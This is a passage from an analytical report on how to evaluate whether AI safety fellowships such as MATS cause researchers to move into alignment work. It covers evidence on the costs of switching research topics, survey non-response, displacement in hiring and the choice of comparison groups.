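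*Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* compares biomedical researchers with themselves at other times and finds that a rise of one standard deviation in specialisation goes with 25.7% more citations per paper. The advantage shrinks over a career but does not become a disadvantage at any career stage observed. This result is compatible with the previous one, despite the apparent contradiction, because a person can change topics constantly within a narrow speciality. Both results suggest that researchers are penalised more for moving to a distant topic than for moving to a nearby one.

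Most scientists don't move far from their topics, or at least not all at once. Gautheron (2023), in *Balancing Specialization and Adaptation in a Transforming Scientific Landscape*, cites a study by Aleta and colleagues of 103,246 physicists over 26 years. It found that a majority had drifted to entirely different topics by the end of their careers, though often within the same general area. Gautheron also cites older work by the sociologist Thomas Gieryn, who noted that scientists usually work on several problems at once and may add one, replace one, or let one lapse. A researcher who adds alignment to their existing work will look quite different in panel data from one who drops everything for it. A rule that requires safety papers to be half of someone's output may detect the addition only years later, when the older problems have lapsed.

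### Knowledge, co-authors and tenure

Gautheron studied why some scientists move further than others when their field changes. He followed 2,094 high-energy physicists who worked on theory or on connecting theory to experiment. He compared their papers from 2000 to 2009 with those from 2015 to 2019, when new questions were coming less from particle colliders and more from astrophysical experiments. A statistical model sorted the vocabulary of 186,162 abstracts into research areas, and he used these to measure each physicist's mix of areas in each period.

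Two such snapshots show that an area such as dark matter gained attention and that others lost it, but not who moved where or why. Gautheron used a mathematical framework called optimal transport, first developed to find the cheapest way of moving goods to where people need them. He applied it in reverse, inferring from the shifts that had happened how difficult moves between areas must have been. The pattern fitted a community that limits how much it has to learn. Physicists tended to go where they could still use much of what they knew, and the growth of dark matter research drew heavily on people from neutrino physics and the electroweak sector, the part of particle physics that deals with two of the basic forces.

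Gautheron divides physicists' social capital, meaning the knowledge and contacts available through co-authors, into two parts. Physicists whose co-authors covered a wide range of areas changed topics more and broadened their own work, while those with large networks, which he calls "power", changed less. Social capital mattered more for moves between distant areas than between neighbouring ones. Keeping the same affiliation made no discernible difference once he allowed for academic age, although he warns that the affiliation data are noisy.

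These are associations, and a physicist who already wants to study dark matter may seek out co-authors who work on it. The cohort, like Jurgens's panel, also misses anyone who left the field altogether, because it includes only people with at least five papers in the field in both periods.

Earlier work by Tripodi and colleagues, as summarised by Gautheron, also supports the co-author finding. Physicists were more likely to explore areas to which their collaborators connected them, especially areas far from their main speciality. An expert co-author can supply the methods, reading list and sense of which problems are tractable that a newcomer would otherwise need a year or two to acquire. An alignment fellowship with a good mentor offers much the same. So an analyst should record how many of each person's co-authors had published on safety before the treatment began. Someone who already had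 two such co-authors was probably already moving towards the field, and publication data contain few other signs of that inclination. But co-authors met through the fellowship may be part of how it works, so adjusting for them could remove some of the effect under study.

Tenure, the permanent appointment that American universities grant to some professors after several years' probation, changes how much risk a scientist can take. *Tenure and Research Trajectories* (Tripodi et al., 2024) traced more than 12,000 US faculty members in 15 disciplines. Their output rose steeply before tenure and peaked just before the decision. Afterwards they produced more novel and risky work, and fewer highly cited papers. Among scientists of the same career age who got tenure in different years, the shift followed the tenure decision more closely than age. Novel work need not be on a new topic, but the result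 suggests that an assistant professor interested in alignment might well wait for tenure before switching. If so, a panel study that stopped following such people two years after a workshop would miss many of the switches the workshop had caused, along with those that would have happened anyway.

### The pivot penalty

The largest study of how far scientists move, and what happens when they do, is by Hill, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *The Pivot Penalty in Research*. They measured the distance between a new paper and its author's earlier work from the journals that each cites, using the same formula as the topic distance above. If r is the list of shares of the new paper's references that go to each journal, and R is the same list for the author's earlier papers, pivot size is

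pivot = 1 − (r · R) / (|r| |R|)

Suppose a researcher's earlier references went 80% to a vision journal and 20% to a general ML journal, with none to a journal on human judgment. Her new paper gives these three journals 20%, 30% and 50%. Then R = (0.8, 0.2, 0) and r = (0.2, 0.3, 0.5), and the sum of products is

0.8 × 0.2 + 0.2 × 0.3 + 0 × 0.5 = 0.22

The two lengths are about 0.825 and 0.616, so the pivot is 1 − 0.22 / (0.825 × 0.616), or about 0.57.

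Hill and colleagues calculated the size of the pivot for 25.8 million papers and compared it with the chance of a hit, meaning a paper among the 5% most cited in its field and year. Hits made up 7.4% of the papers with the smallest pivots and 2.2% of those with the largest. The decline appeared across fields, career stages, levels of productivity, team arrangements and funding situations, and it has become steeper over time.

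Some of the gap reflects who pivots. If less-cited scientists move further, perhaps because they have less to lose, their papers will lower the hit rate of large pivots even if pivoting itself has no effect. Comparing papers by the same author removes differences between scientists that stay constant over a career, and this shrinks the gap but doesn't eliminate it. The comparison still can't account for changes during a career. A scientist may move when her old line of work runs out, or when she loses the grant that paid for it.

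### Retractions and COVID-19

Hill and colleagues therefore looked for events that moved scientists for reasons outside their control. One was the retraction of a paper, which gives researchers who had built on it a reason to work on something else. Few of them could have predicted it. The study used the difference-in-differences design described earlier to compare 164,988 affected authors with matched controls, before and after the retraction. Relative to the controls, the affected authors' average pivot rose by 0.025 and their hit rate fell by 0.4 percentage points.

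The direction agrees with the main result, but the sizes match less closely. If pivoting caused the whole fall, a drop of 0.4 points in hit rate for a 0.025 increase in pivot size would scale to 16 points for a move from 0 to 1, whereas the gap between the smallest and largest pivots in the full data is only 5.2 points. Being forced to move may be much worse than choosing to, and the affected authors may have had higher hit rates to begin with, which would make the same proportional loss larger in points.

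A retraction may also reduce citations by damaging trust in a researcher. *The Retraction Penalty* finds that when a researcher has a paper retracted, their earlier work is cited less too. When the researchers had not reported the error themselves, citations to papers they had published six to ten years earlier fell by 7.2%. Those papers had not changed, so the drop presumably came from lost trust. Researchers who had merely built on a retracted paper should lose less trust, but some of their own results may now be in doubt. The 0.4 points are therefore better evidence about the effect of a retraction than about the effect of a pivot.

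COVID-19 instead drew scientists towards a new subject. The median pivot of papers on COVID-19 was 0.82, against 0.60 for other papers, so scientists responding to the pandemic typically moved a long way from their earlier work. Within COVID-19 research, too, impact was lower for those who had moved further. This makes it harder to attribute the penalty to large pivots leading to obscure topics, because COVID-19 research was very widely read. But scientists chose whether to work on the pandemic, and those who made large pivots differed in other ways from those who made small ones. For example, a virologist could contribute with a small pivot, while an economist needed a large one. How ML researchers respond to events in AI is a separate question, covered under public events and warnings.

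### Why fewer citations do not make a switch a mistake

*Evaluation Summary and Metrics* (Kao and Reinstein, 2025) reports criticisms from the only outside evaluator, who reviewed an earlier version of the study. These are one person's doubts, but several matter for alignment. The evaluator thought the benefits of pivoting had received too little attention, that the timing of rewards or changes in what journals prefer might explain part of the result, and that fields might have been a better basis for measuring distance than journals.

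For anyone judging a fellowship, the most obvious worry is how long the penalty lasts. It is measured on single papers, and a person's first paper in a new area is likely to be among her weakest. If her fifth is as good as anything she wrote before, the move lowered her impact for two or three years, as one would expect from retraining. A panel can check this by numbering each switcher's safety papers and comparing the later ones with the earlier ones. This only works for people who wrote enough safety papers to compare, and it may leave out those who found the change hardest, since they may have given up after one.

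Changes in journals' preferences could produce a penalty for changing topics even if the research is just as good. If editors and reviewers increasingly expect authors to know a speciality's conventions and cite its standard works, outsiders will publish in less prominent journals and receive fewer citations.

Measuring distance by journals works especially badly in ML, because papers on very different topics cite the same few conferences. Suppose 80% of a reinforcement learning researcher's references are to general ML conferences and 20% are to robotics ones. After she moves to alignment, 80% are still to general ML conferences, but the other 20% are to language ones. Her pivot is only 0.06, although she has changed her subject completely. In physics or biology, where specialities have their own journals, a comparable move would probably score much higher. An alignment panel should therefore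 measure distance from the text of papers or from the individual works they cite, and shouldn't expect its numbers to match those of Hill and colleagues.

Even if the penalty is real and measured perfectly, it compares pivots with papers that stayed close to their authors' earlier topics, and a researcher who moved might not have done as well as those papers by staying. Suppose a researcher's speciality is fading, so that her chance of a hit will fall from 6% to 2% if she stays and to 3% if she moves. If she moves, she appears to have lost three percentage points compared with colleagues in healthy specialities, who still have a 6% chance, but she has gained one compared with staying.

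Citations also reflect how much other researchers use a paper, which for alignment can differ widely from what a funder wants. The PhD student who left image segmentation might have had a 7% chance of a hit there and have only a 2% chance with her paper on misleading language models. A funder who cares about safety would still prefer the second paper if segmentation already has plenty of capable people. But the lower chance of a hit hurts the student because hiring committees look at citations, and this is one reason some researchers with a sincere interest in alignment never move. Grants can compensate for such losses, and the evidence on funding offers helps estimate how much money that would take.

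Only 2.2% of papers are hits at the largest pivots, and 7.4% at the smallest. A fellowship whose fellows publish ten papers in total would expect fewer than one hit at either rate, so its staff could not tell from the number of hits whether the switches were worthwhile.

### Changing discipline before a PhD

If the penalty comes from giving up expertise, reputation and contacts, people who have hardly acquired any should lose little by changing topics. Xiang, David and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots*, using all 171,347 applications to PhD programmes at a large US public university between 2013 and 2023. In 38.5% of them, the applicant's previous degree was in a different subject from the programme. The researchers used the text of about ten million research abstracts to measure how far apart the two subjects were.

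Even at this stage, changing subject was associated with a lower chance of admission. The average change went with a drop of 0.80 percentage points, after controlling for grades, test scores, undergraduate university and other recorded differences. The overall admission rate was 15.0%, so this is about 5% fewer offers, roughly the same as the effect of an undergraduate average 0.06 points lower on a four-point scale. Applicants who changed subject also had somewhat lower grades to begin with, averaging 3.53 for the larger moves compared with 3.61 for those who stayed.

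Among those who enrolled, the average change of subject was associated with a 10.7% lower hazard of graduating, though the data are compatible with anything from about 1% to 19%. A lower hazard can mean that people take longer to graduate, that fewer ever do, or both. Students who had changed subject published about as much as the others, received about as many citations, and were no more likely to be in the top fifth of their cohort. There was therefore no sign of the gamble that advocates of crossing disciplines sometimes describe, in which most people do worse and a few do brilliantly.

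Selection at admission could bias every later comparison. If committees are harder on people from other subjects, those they admit have met a higher standard and may be stronger in ways the data don't record. Moving could then have harmed their publication record even though it equals that of people who stayed in their subject.

The most interesting result for alignment is that the penalty was smaller for applicants with a recommender who had published in the target field. It was about 0.009 per unit of distance for them and 0.035 for other applicants, a reduction of 74%. The difference was not statistically significant on the study's main measure of distance, although it was on two others. It also doesn't show that the letter itself helped. Applicants can usually get such a letter only by having worked with someone in the field, so it may reflect experience or commitment that the committee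 would have noticed anyway.

A fellowship gives its participants this kind of referee, and some of its effect on later careers may come from the mentor's recommendation letter rather than from what they learned. A study could look for this by checking whether fellows who later applied for PhDs or jobs used their mentor as a referee. But it couldn't use Xiang and colleagues' measure of distance, because that measure gives a distance of zero to any computer science graduate who enters a computer science PhD, whether to work on alignment or on databases. Xiang and colleagues' study applies more directly to physicists, mathematicians and philosophers who move into alignment.

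### What may carry over to machine learning

The closest precedent within ML is the arrival of deep learning, the use of neural networks with many layers. In 2012, a network called AlexNet did far better than its rivals at recognising images, and within a few years research at the leading conferences had largely shifted from older statistical methods to deep learning. Bao, Lu and Li (2025), in *Persistence Paradox in Dynamic Science*, traced the careers of more than 5,000 scientists who had been active at the top ML venues in the decade before. Successful researchers and members of established teams adapted more slowly. Researchers whose new work overlapped more with their old work published more papers, but after the change those papers had less impact. Most researchers kept a moderate overlap, even though impact per author kept rising as overlap fell further.

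This result for impact is nearly the reverse of what Hill and colleagues found for science as a whole. Much of the difference is probably due to which topics the researchers moved to. Pivot size doesn't capture this, because it measures only how far someone has moved from her own past work. After 2012, ML researchers who left their old topics were mostly moving to the same topics as their readers, reviewers and conferences, and their old expertise was losing value. Bao and colleagues report that the result holds after checks for the popularity of topics and for the loss of people who stopped publishing. They limit their claims to a fast change of this kind in a field organised around conferences.

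It isn't clear which of the two cases alignment resembles. Given the growth that Silva and Oduro found, researchers who move into the popular parts of safety work may well gain readers. Alignment in the strict sense is much smaller, and those who take up scalable oversight may be leaving a large audience for a small one. Alignment also doesn't make other ML expertise obsolete, as deep learning did with some older methods, so researchers can ignore it much more comfortably than they could ignore neural networks in 2016.

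Learning a new area should take less effort in ML than Gautheron found it does in physics, because an ML project can take months, code and trained models are often public, and the same methods serve many topics. ML researchers would therefore probably try alignment more readily than physicists try a new area, and leave more readily after a single paper, which is another reason to require more than one safety paper before counting a switch. Because methods carry over between topics, a researcher's methods may also predict her next topic better than her previous topic does. Someone who trains models with reinforcement learning or studies their internal workings can use most of the same tools in alignment, and has less to learn than someone who proves theorems about sampling algorithms. If a fellowship draws mainly on people whose methods transfer easily, a comparison group matched only on topic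 and career stage would contain fewer such people, and the fellowship would get credit for switches that were due more to what its fellows already knew.

The peak in the 20th career year is the finding least likely to carry over to ML. The field has grown so fast that few of its researchers have twenty years' experience, and many researchers leave universities for companies, where tenure doesn't exist and a manager may decide what they work on. The finding that established researchers move more slowly has better support, because Bao and colleagues saw it in ML and Gautheron saw something similar among physicists with large networks. A programme for well-known professors is therefore likely to produce fewer switches than one for students, even if it is equally good at persuading people, so comparing the two by their raw numbers of switchers would favour the student programme.

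## Whom fellowships select and what they report

The number of switchers a fellowship produces depends on whom it admits as well as what it does for them. MATS, one of the largest alignment fellowships, gives each fellow a research project under an experienced mentor. MATS advertised its autumn 2026 programme as lasting ten weeks, mainly in Berkeley and London, and paying $5,000 a month plus housing, meals, travel and a computing budget. Many fellows then apply for an extension of about four months. In 2024, MATS awarded extensions based on mentors' endorsements, research plans and funding that applicants had secured elsewhere. Extension fellows have therefore been selected twice, which matters when using their results to judge the fellowship.

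### How MATS chooses its fellows

About 2,200 people applied to MATS for summer 2026, and about 120 received offers. In an analysis of its own admissions, MATS (2026) describes three stages. A language model first screened out applicants who clearly fell short. The programme then used language models to score the rest, and the top 600 or so could apply to particular mentors, who ranked them. For experimental research, according to MATS, the second-stage score was

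score = 0.50 × research skills + 0.35 × technical execution + 0.15 × soft skills

Before adding the research score to this sum, MATS multiplies it by 1.0 if the applicant's experience is directly relevant to the projects she applied for, by 0.85 if it is in an adjacent area, and by 0.60 if it is distant. Suppose two applicants each earn 80 out of 100 on every part. One has already worked on closely related problems, so her total stays at 80. The other is the PhD student who worked on image segmentation. If MATS treats her experience as distant, her total drops to 64, which could keep her out of the last stage.

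MATS also screens directly for interest in safety. Its early screening included a score for "theory of change" alignment, apparently a measure of how well applicants' thinking about reducing AI risk fits the programme's aims. Of the types of reference, one from a safety organisation best predicted whether mentors ranked an applicant. In 2023, MATS said its ideal applicant would know as much about the field as someone who had completed an introductory alignment course, and would want a career reducing catastrophic risk from AI.

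A mentor who has only ten weeks with a fellow has good reasons to prefer someone already inclined toward safety work. But this preference means that MATS selects for inclination, which publication data mostly miss. MATS also invites technical researchers with no ML experience, so a physicist may arrive firmly committed to safety even though none of her papers show it.

Admission and later performance are both hard to predict from application forms. In three earlier cohorts, the information in applications explained 8%, 34% and 26% of the variation in mentors' ratings of their fellows. Scores on CodeSignal, a commercial programming test, did predict admission. A randomly chosen admitted applicant had a higher score than a randomly chosen rejected one 70% to 78% of the time. But the scores had almost no relation to mentors' ratings.

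Only admitted applicants have mentor ratings, and any predictor will look weak in such a narrow group. The ratings also measure performance during the fellowship. An applicant's earlier commitment might predict that poorly but strongly predict whether she would have worked on safety anyway. Weak predictors of mentor ratings therefore don't show that MATS chooses almost at random and so ends up with fellows like the people it rejects.

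### What the programmes report

In 2026, an independent evaluation specialist audited what 17 programmes had published about their results, including MATS, most of the other well-known research fellowships, and some courses and policy programmes. None had published any comparison group, although all of them score their applicants and reject most. Only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their figures.

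| Published by the programme | Programmes out of 17 |
|---|---|
| A comparison group or follow-up of rejected applicants | 0 |
| Outcome measures chosen before a cohort began | 0 |
| Full cost per outcome | 1 |
| Response rate for the outcome survey | 2 |
| Caveats beside the main figure | 2 |

The audit covers only published material, so a programme with a zero may have done the work without publishing it. The auditor used AI to find the figures and then checked each one against the programme's own pages.

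In its call for summer 2026 applications, MATS said that about 80% of its alumni worked directly in AI safety or security and about 10% had co-founded start-ups in the field. It gave a total of 446 fellows but no response rate, so the 80% could be a share of all of them or only of those MATS had heard from.

LASR Labs, a 13-week London programme in which teams of three or four write a paper, says 90% of its alumni have gone on to work in AI safety or security. It doesn't give the number of alumni or explain how it calculated the figure. LASR Labs gave the same figure in an earlier call for applications, so either the rate has been very stable or nobody has updated the figure. According to the audit, cohorts have 12 to 16 people, so one person changes a cohort's rate by 6 to 8 percentage points.

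The most informative of these claims comes from a donation appeal by Talos Network, which prepares people for AI policy jobs in Europe. Talos reports that 58 of its 83 alumni from 2022 to 2025 (70%) moved into roles contributing directly to AI policy and safety. If 83 is everyone who completed the programme, non-response does not bias this figure. But people in policy jobs rarely publish ML papers, so a panel of ML researchers would miss most of these alumni.

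BlueDot Impact, which teaches courses on AI safety, advertises that 25% of its graduates take "impactful roles" within six months. The auditor found no definition of such a role, no number of graduates and no explanation of the method. The 25% could be a better or worse result than LASR's 90%, because BlueDot's courses take people at an earlier stage, and some of them may have had little intention of changing jobs.

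AI Safety Camp, which brings newcomers together to work on projects, reports that its alumni have taken 43 jobs in AI safety and started ten organisations. These counts can't be turned into a success rate without knowing how many people took part. They are also cumulative, so an older programme will tend to look better than a newer one.

AI Safety Camp paid Arb Research, a consultancy, for an outside assessment and published it in full. In a fundraising appeal, the camp gave a preliminary result of one new safety researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000 of funding. That estimate is too low if it includes people who would have become safety researchers anyway. If they make up half of those counted, the cost per additional researcher is $24,000 to $60,000. Arb warned that the camp draws people who are already interested in AI safety, so those whose involvement rose sharply afterwards may not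 have needed it.

A donor who had taken part in AI Safety Camp commented on the appeal *This might be the last AI Safety Camp* that the assessment mostly consisted of asking alumni what they had thought of the camp and what they were doing now. The favourable results didn't surprise the donor, because colleagues who had attended said much the same. The donor thought the assessors had even missed some people, and their data had left out a grant to the donor's own project until the donor pointed it out. The assessment may therefore have missed some successes, but asking alumni these questions can't show which successes the camp caused.

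The auditor observed that the programmes with the most money tended to publish the least, with AI Safety Camp as the main example of a programme with little money that published a lot. MATS replied that the camp had probably commissioned its assessment because its fundraising was failing, whereas programmes with secure funding had less reason to. MATS added that it has the most money of these programmes and shares a lot of data. Seventeen programmes are too few to establish a relationship between funding and openness.

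ML4Good runs short bootcamps and chooses about 20 participants for each from 130 to 150 applicants. The audit prompted it to publish an assessment it had previously used only in a funding application. The assessment includes a survey response rate, an estimate for people who didn't respond and a full cost per outcome. It has no comparison group either, but ML4Good intends to include one for its next cohort. ML4Good also asks applicants to commit in advance to answering surveys after the bootcamp, which is an easy way to reduce the next problem.

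### What non-response can hide

In its 2024 alumni survey, MATS heard from 46% of the people it asked, and 78% of those were working on alignment. As with people missing from a panel, the two extreme cases, in which none or all of the others work on alignment, set limits on the true share. If r is the response rate and p the share of respondents in the field, the limits are r × p and r × p + (1 − r). For MATS, this gives

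0.46 × 0.78 ≈ 0.36

0.36 + 0.54 = 0.90

The true share therefore lies between about 36% and 90%. The gap between these limits always equals the share of people who didn't respond, so narrowing it to ten points would take a 90% response rate. A larger survey with the same response rate wouldn't narrow it.

Neither extreme is likely, because alumni who left the field probably have less reason to answer a survey from MATS, but some who stayed will also have been too busy. If non-respondents were half as likely as respondents to work on alignment, about 57% of all alumni would work on it. This is only an illustration, but it shows how far the headline figure could fall under a fairly mild assumption.

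MATS followed up a smaller group in more detail. Of the 63 fellows in its winter 2023–24 programme, 36 continued into the extension. About five months after the extension ended, 18 of the 36 answered MATS's questions about their work. Eleven (61%) were working full-time on AI safety, four were doing some safety-related work, and three had no job. Depending on what the other 18 were doing, between 31% and 81% of the 36 were working full-time on safety.

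What counts as working full-time also matters. A third of respondents were doing independent research and 22% were in PhD programmes, while few had found a job at an established safety organisation. Someone on a six-month research grant and someone with a permanent post both count as successes, but the first may well have left the field a year later.

Alumni can also be traced without their help. An independent researcher went through the LinkedIn profiles of 647 participants in nine fellowships, including MATS, and found that about 80% were working in AI safety. The audit dates this dataset to January 2024, but it is probably about two years more recent, since a commenter compared its 218 MATS profiles with the 446 fellows MATS claimed when recruiting for summer 2026.

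Looking people up avoids survey fatigue, but it misses alumni who don't mention the fellowship on their profile. The researcher estimates that the dataset covers a third to a half of all alumni. A former fellow who now works in finance has less reason to mention the fellowship. Some people in the dataset were still fellows at the time. The researcher produced the 80% figure quickly, with AI tools and without a written definition of safety work, and describes it as a rough indication.

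| Source of the figure | Share of alumni covered | In safety work, among those covered | Lowest possible share | Highest possible share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATS survey, 2024 | 46% | 78% | 36% | 90% |
| Extension fellows of MATS, 2024 | 50% | 61% | 31% | 81% |
| LinkedIn profiles, if they cover a third of alumni | 33% | 80% | 27% | 93% |
| LinkedIn profiles, if they cover half of alumni | 50% | 80% | 40% | 90% |

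MATS's own figures and the LinkedIn profiles both come out near 80%, but their agreement adds little confidence because both methods probably miss people who have lost touch with the field.

A later MATS survey, from the third quarter of 2025, has 123 respondents and no stated response rate. MATS treats the results as an upper bound because alumni chose whether to answer and successful ones were more likely to. The breakdown by cohort also seems to contain an error. It lists 94% of the 18 respondents from one recent cohort as working at a safety organisation and 100% as working at a frontier lab (a company that builds the most capable models). Some people could belong in both categories, since these companies have safety teams, but that can't be true of nearly everyone. The breakdown isn't usable until someone has checked how the responses were coded.

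### People who attend more than one programme

The LinkedIn dataset is more useful for showing how people move between fellowships. Of the 647 people, 139 (21.5%) had done at least one other fellowship. Eighty had done one before and 72 afterwards, so 13 had done both. These numbers are probably too low, because people with a prestigious fellowship on their profile may leave out an earlier, less selective one.

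If a researcher attends ERA, a fellowship based in Cambridge, then MATS, and then joins a safety team, both programmes can count her as a success, and a funder who added up their placements would count her twice. Double counting affects some programmes more than others. About 20% of ERA alumni went on to another fellowship, compared with 7% of MATS alumni, and 15% of MATS alumni had done another fellowship beforehand.

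A panel study should record every programme a person attends, with dates. Otherwise, researchers studying MATS will count a fellow who has already been through ERA as untreated until she starts MATS. They also have to decide what to compare MATS with. In winter 2023–24, one MATS fellow said that without MATS they would have joined the Astra Fellowship, a similar programme running in Berkeley at the same time. In that case, closing MATS alone might have made very little difference to the field, though closing every fellowship could still have left it with one fewer researcher.

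### What fellows would have done otherwise

The programmes that address what would have happened without them do so by asking their own participants. In the 2024 survey, 78% of respondents said that a publication of theirs "possibly" or "probably" would not have happened without MATS. This figure is hard to use because it combines the two answers. Suppose 50% said "possibly" and 30% of them were right, while 28% said "probably" and 75% of them were right. Then only 36% of respondents would have had a publication that depended on MATS.

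Ten per cent of alumni also said that MATS had brought a publication forward by more than six months, and 14% by one to six months. To give any of these answers, people had to imagine a career they didn't have, so a grateful fellow may give the programme too much credit and a confident one too little. Some alumni do have fairly specific knowledge. A founder of Apollo Research, which tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has said that it would not exist without MATS (a "never" in the terms used earlier). A founder of Timaeus, another safety organisation, thinks its research programme would probably have come about anyway, but with a delay of more than a year (a "later").

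MATS has better evidence from the start of its winter 2023–24 programme, when it asked fellows what they would most likely be doing that winter if MATS didn't exist. The most common answer, at 24%, was independent alignment research without a mentor. Another 13% would have done alignment research with a mentor, 21% would have worked at a technology company on something other than alignment, and 13% would have taken classes. So between 24% and 37% of the fellows expected to do alignment research without MATS, depending on how many chose both of the first two answers.

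The fellows answered before they had any reason to be grateful to MATS, but their answers cover only one winter. Some of those at technology companies might have moved into alignment a year later, and some of those planning to work alone might have given up after three months without a mentor. It would be easy and cheap to ask every applicant the same question on the application form and then check what the rejected applicants actually did.

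The auditor also highlighted that 30% of MATS alumni would have taken part without a stipend. The auditor argued that people this motivated are the most likely to have entered alignment anyway, so what looks like the programme's effect may come from whom it selects. Earlier figures from MATS are similar, with 35% willing to take part without a stipend and an average minimum acceptable stipend of $2,160 a month.

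The result shows that many fellows wanted the fellowship badly, but they may also have needed it. Someone who can't find a mentor anywhere else has more reason to come unpaid than someone with three other offers. The question removed only the stipend, not the housing, food and office that MATS provides, and some alumni explained their answers by mentioning these benefits, their savings or a job they could return to. Willingness to work unpaid therefore partly reflects wealth. Alumni also answered knowing how the fellowship had turned out, and the question didn't reach people who had stayed away because the stipend was too low.

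Suppose 80 of 100 fellows end up in alignment. If the 30 who would have come unpaid had a 90% chance of getting there without the fellowship, and the other 70 had a 40% chance, then 55 would have got there anyway and the fellowship added 25. If the chances were 60% and 30%, then 39 would have got there anyway and the fellowship added 41. The share who would have come unpaid is 30% in both cases, so a funder can't use it to tell which case is closer to the truth.

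MATS's admissions criteria are stronger evidence of prior inclination than the stipend answers, because they show that the programme looks for it. LASR Labs likewise describes itself as a good fit for people who want to join a technical safety team within a year. People who apply on that basis have usually begun planning the move. Fellows therefore can't usefully be compared with the average ML researcher, since most ML researchers never apply for such a programme. It is unknown how many fellows would have entered the field without help, because many people who plan a career change never make it. Rejected applicants are a useful comparison group because they had similar plans.

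### Who else would have got the job

A fellowship that gets someone a job in alignment may not have added anyone to the field, because the employer might otherwise have hired another candidate who was just as good. The auditor called this the second part of the counterfactual and found that none of the 17 programmes had published anything about it.

Suppose 30 fellows find jobs at safety organisations, and 12 of them would have found one without the fellowship. Of the other 18 jobs, eight would have stayed empty and ten would have gone to equally good runners-up. The fellowship therefore added eight researchers, plus any of the ten runners-up who find other safety work. If four do, the field has gained 12 people, whereas a study that followed only the fellows would have counted 18.

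This can also distort a study that uses rejected applicants as its comparison group. Suppose there are 100 fellows, 100 equally able rejected applicants, and 60 junior jobs that only these 200 people can fill. Without the fellowship, each group would get 30 jobs. With it, the fellows get 45 and the rejected applicants get 15. The study would find a gap of 30 percentage points, although the fellowship raised the fellows' chances by only 15 points and the field gained nobody. This is called interference between people, and it is worst when fellows and the comparison group apply for the same few jobs.

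In the 2025 alumni survey, 32 respondents credited MATS with improving their research or technical skills, 30 with strengthening their résumé, 24 with professional connections and 21 with a mentor's reference. The commentary published with these counts ranks connections and credentials first, but skills had the highest count. Better skills can help the whole field get more done, while a stronger résumé mostly improves one applicant's chances relative to another's, though it also helps employers find the right person.

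The amount of displacement depends on whether the field is short of good candidates or of jobs. If it is short of jobs, a new candidate mostly takes a place from someone else. At the end of 2025, MATS interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders, and found that the field had many talented junior researchers but too few senior people to supervise them. At some larger organisations, headcount limits prevented teams from hiring even when they had room for more people. An estimated 2,000 to 2,500 fellows will finish research programmes in 2026. This suggests that many junior jobs would have gone to another good candidate if the person hired had not applied.

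The same interviews also give evidence that the people hired are not easily replaced. Organisations have so little time for supervision that they want people who can work almost independently, and they trust a reference from a colleague who has worked with the candidate more than they trust a list of publications. An employer may therefore see two applicants with identical CVs very differently if one has spent three months working with a researcher the employer knows. MATS hires only about 2% of applicants for its own operations posts, but Ryan Kidd of MATS argues that many safety roles need rare skills and commitment to the mission, so having 50 applicants doesn't guarantee a good second choice. However, MATS has an interest in this conclusion, and its report on the interviews summarises impressions without giving counts.

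The objection applies less to new organisations, because their founders create new jobs. If Apollo Research would not exist without MATS, its jobs are additional, although the people who fill them may come from other safety organisations. Independent researchers and PhD students also don't fill fixed vacancies, but they compete for grants and supervisors.

Fellowships also take up mentors' time, which is the resource in shortest supply. Among mentors in the winter 2023–24 programme, 95% said that an additional fellow would take time away from their own projects. A full account would weigh that lost research against whatever the fellows add. Mentors also reported getting better at mentoring, so they recover some of the time later.

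Employers could tell a programme much more about displacement than fellows can. When an organisation hires an alumnus, the programme could ask it who else was on the final list and what it would have done if this person had not applied. The nearest thing to published evidence is from 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, which reported 15 headhunting placements in which the employer hired someone it had not otherwise been considering. A panel could add employers' answers to its job records, but it couldn't get them from publications.

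### How MATS responds

In its reply to the audit, MATS argued that its main goal is to get talented people into AI safety careers as fast as possible, which is why it chooses the strongest applicants. It doesn't expect all of its placements to depend on the program. It also pointed out that a full-time job at a leading safety organisation pays more and is more prestigious than the fellowship, so the best fellows would presumably take one if they could get it.

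That last argument suggests that most fellows had no better offer at the time, which is consistent with the programme helping people enter the field sooner. But it doesn't show how much sooner. Someone without an offer in June may have one in October, in which case the fellowship saved her four months. If speed is the goal, MATS should be judged by the time between application and first job in the field, both for fellows and for similar applicants it turned away. The auditor suggested this in reply to MATS, and thought it would make a study easier.

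One commenter proposed that MATS pick some of its fellows by lottery from among its best applicants. MATS objected that mentors, not its staff, decide whom to take. The mentors are unpaid volunteers, good ones are rarer than good fellows, and the programme has no way to make them supervise someone they did not choose. MATS also believes that transformative AI may be only a few years away, so even one slightly weaker cohort could be a significant loss. These are serious obstacles to a lottery, but not to looking up what happened to past applicants, which changes nobody's chance of a place.

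MATS also replied that its most important results, such as new organisations, senior appointments and influential research, typically take 6 to 18 months to appear, a long wait in such a fast-moving field. That is true for fellows who start this autumn, but MATS has been running for more than four years, and most of its alumni finished long enough ago for such results to be visible. Data on the jobs and papers of earlier cohorts could be collected now.

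Another reply was that detailed evaluations already exist but are not public. MATS says that Coefficient Giving, a major funder of AI safety work, has investigated MATS's impact in depth several times. MATS doubts that an outside evaluator would necessarily do better, because judging safety research requires a detailed understanding of the field, and experts disagree even about whether RLHF has made AI safer. That is a good reason to have specialists judge the research, but an outside evaluator would not need specialist knowledge to find out whether rejected applicants now work at safety organisations.

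Coefficient Giving's unpublished evaluations may be excellent, and it may have seen evidence that would settle some of these questions. Outsiders can't tell whether it followed up with rejected applicants or relied on the same alumni surveys. It could show this by publishing the evaluations' design and overall results, without naming any applicant.

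## Choosing a comparison group

Suppose 10% of fellows' papers were on safety before a fellowship and 60% were afterwards. An analyst has two comparison groups. One contains ML researchers who resemble the fellows in field, seniority, output and institution. The other contains near-miss applicants, whom the programme rejected but whose scores were close to those of the applicants it admitted.

| Group | Safety share before | Safety share after | Change | Estimated effect of the fellowship |
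|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellows | 10% | 60% | 50 points | |
| Matched researchers | 2% | 5% | 3 points | 47 points |
| Near-miss applicants | 9% | 42% | 33 points | 17 points |

Both estimates use the same fellows. They differ by 30 points because the near-misses moved into safety work much faster than the matched researchers did. The comparison with matched researchers makes the fellowship look nearly three times as effective as the comparison with near-misses does. People who apply to an alignment fellowship are usually interested in alignment already, so 47 points is almost certainly too high. The 17-point estimate could be too low if some near-misses joined another programme, or too high if rejection put others off.

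### ML researchers at large

The easiest comparison group to assemble is everyone in the panel who wasn't a fellow. Comparing fellows with them accounts for changes that affect the whole field, such as the rapid growth of safety research since 2020.

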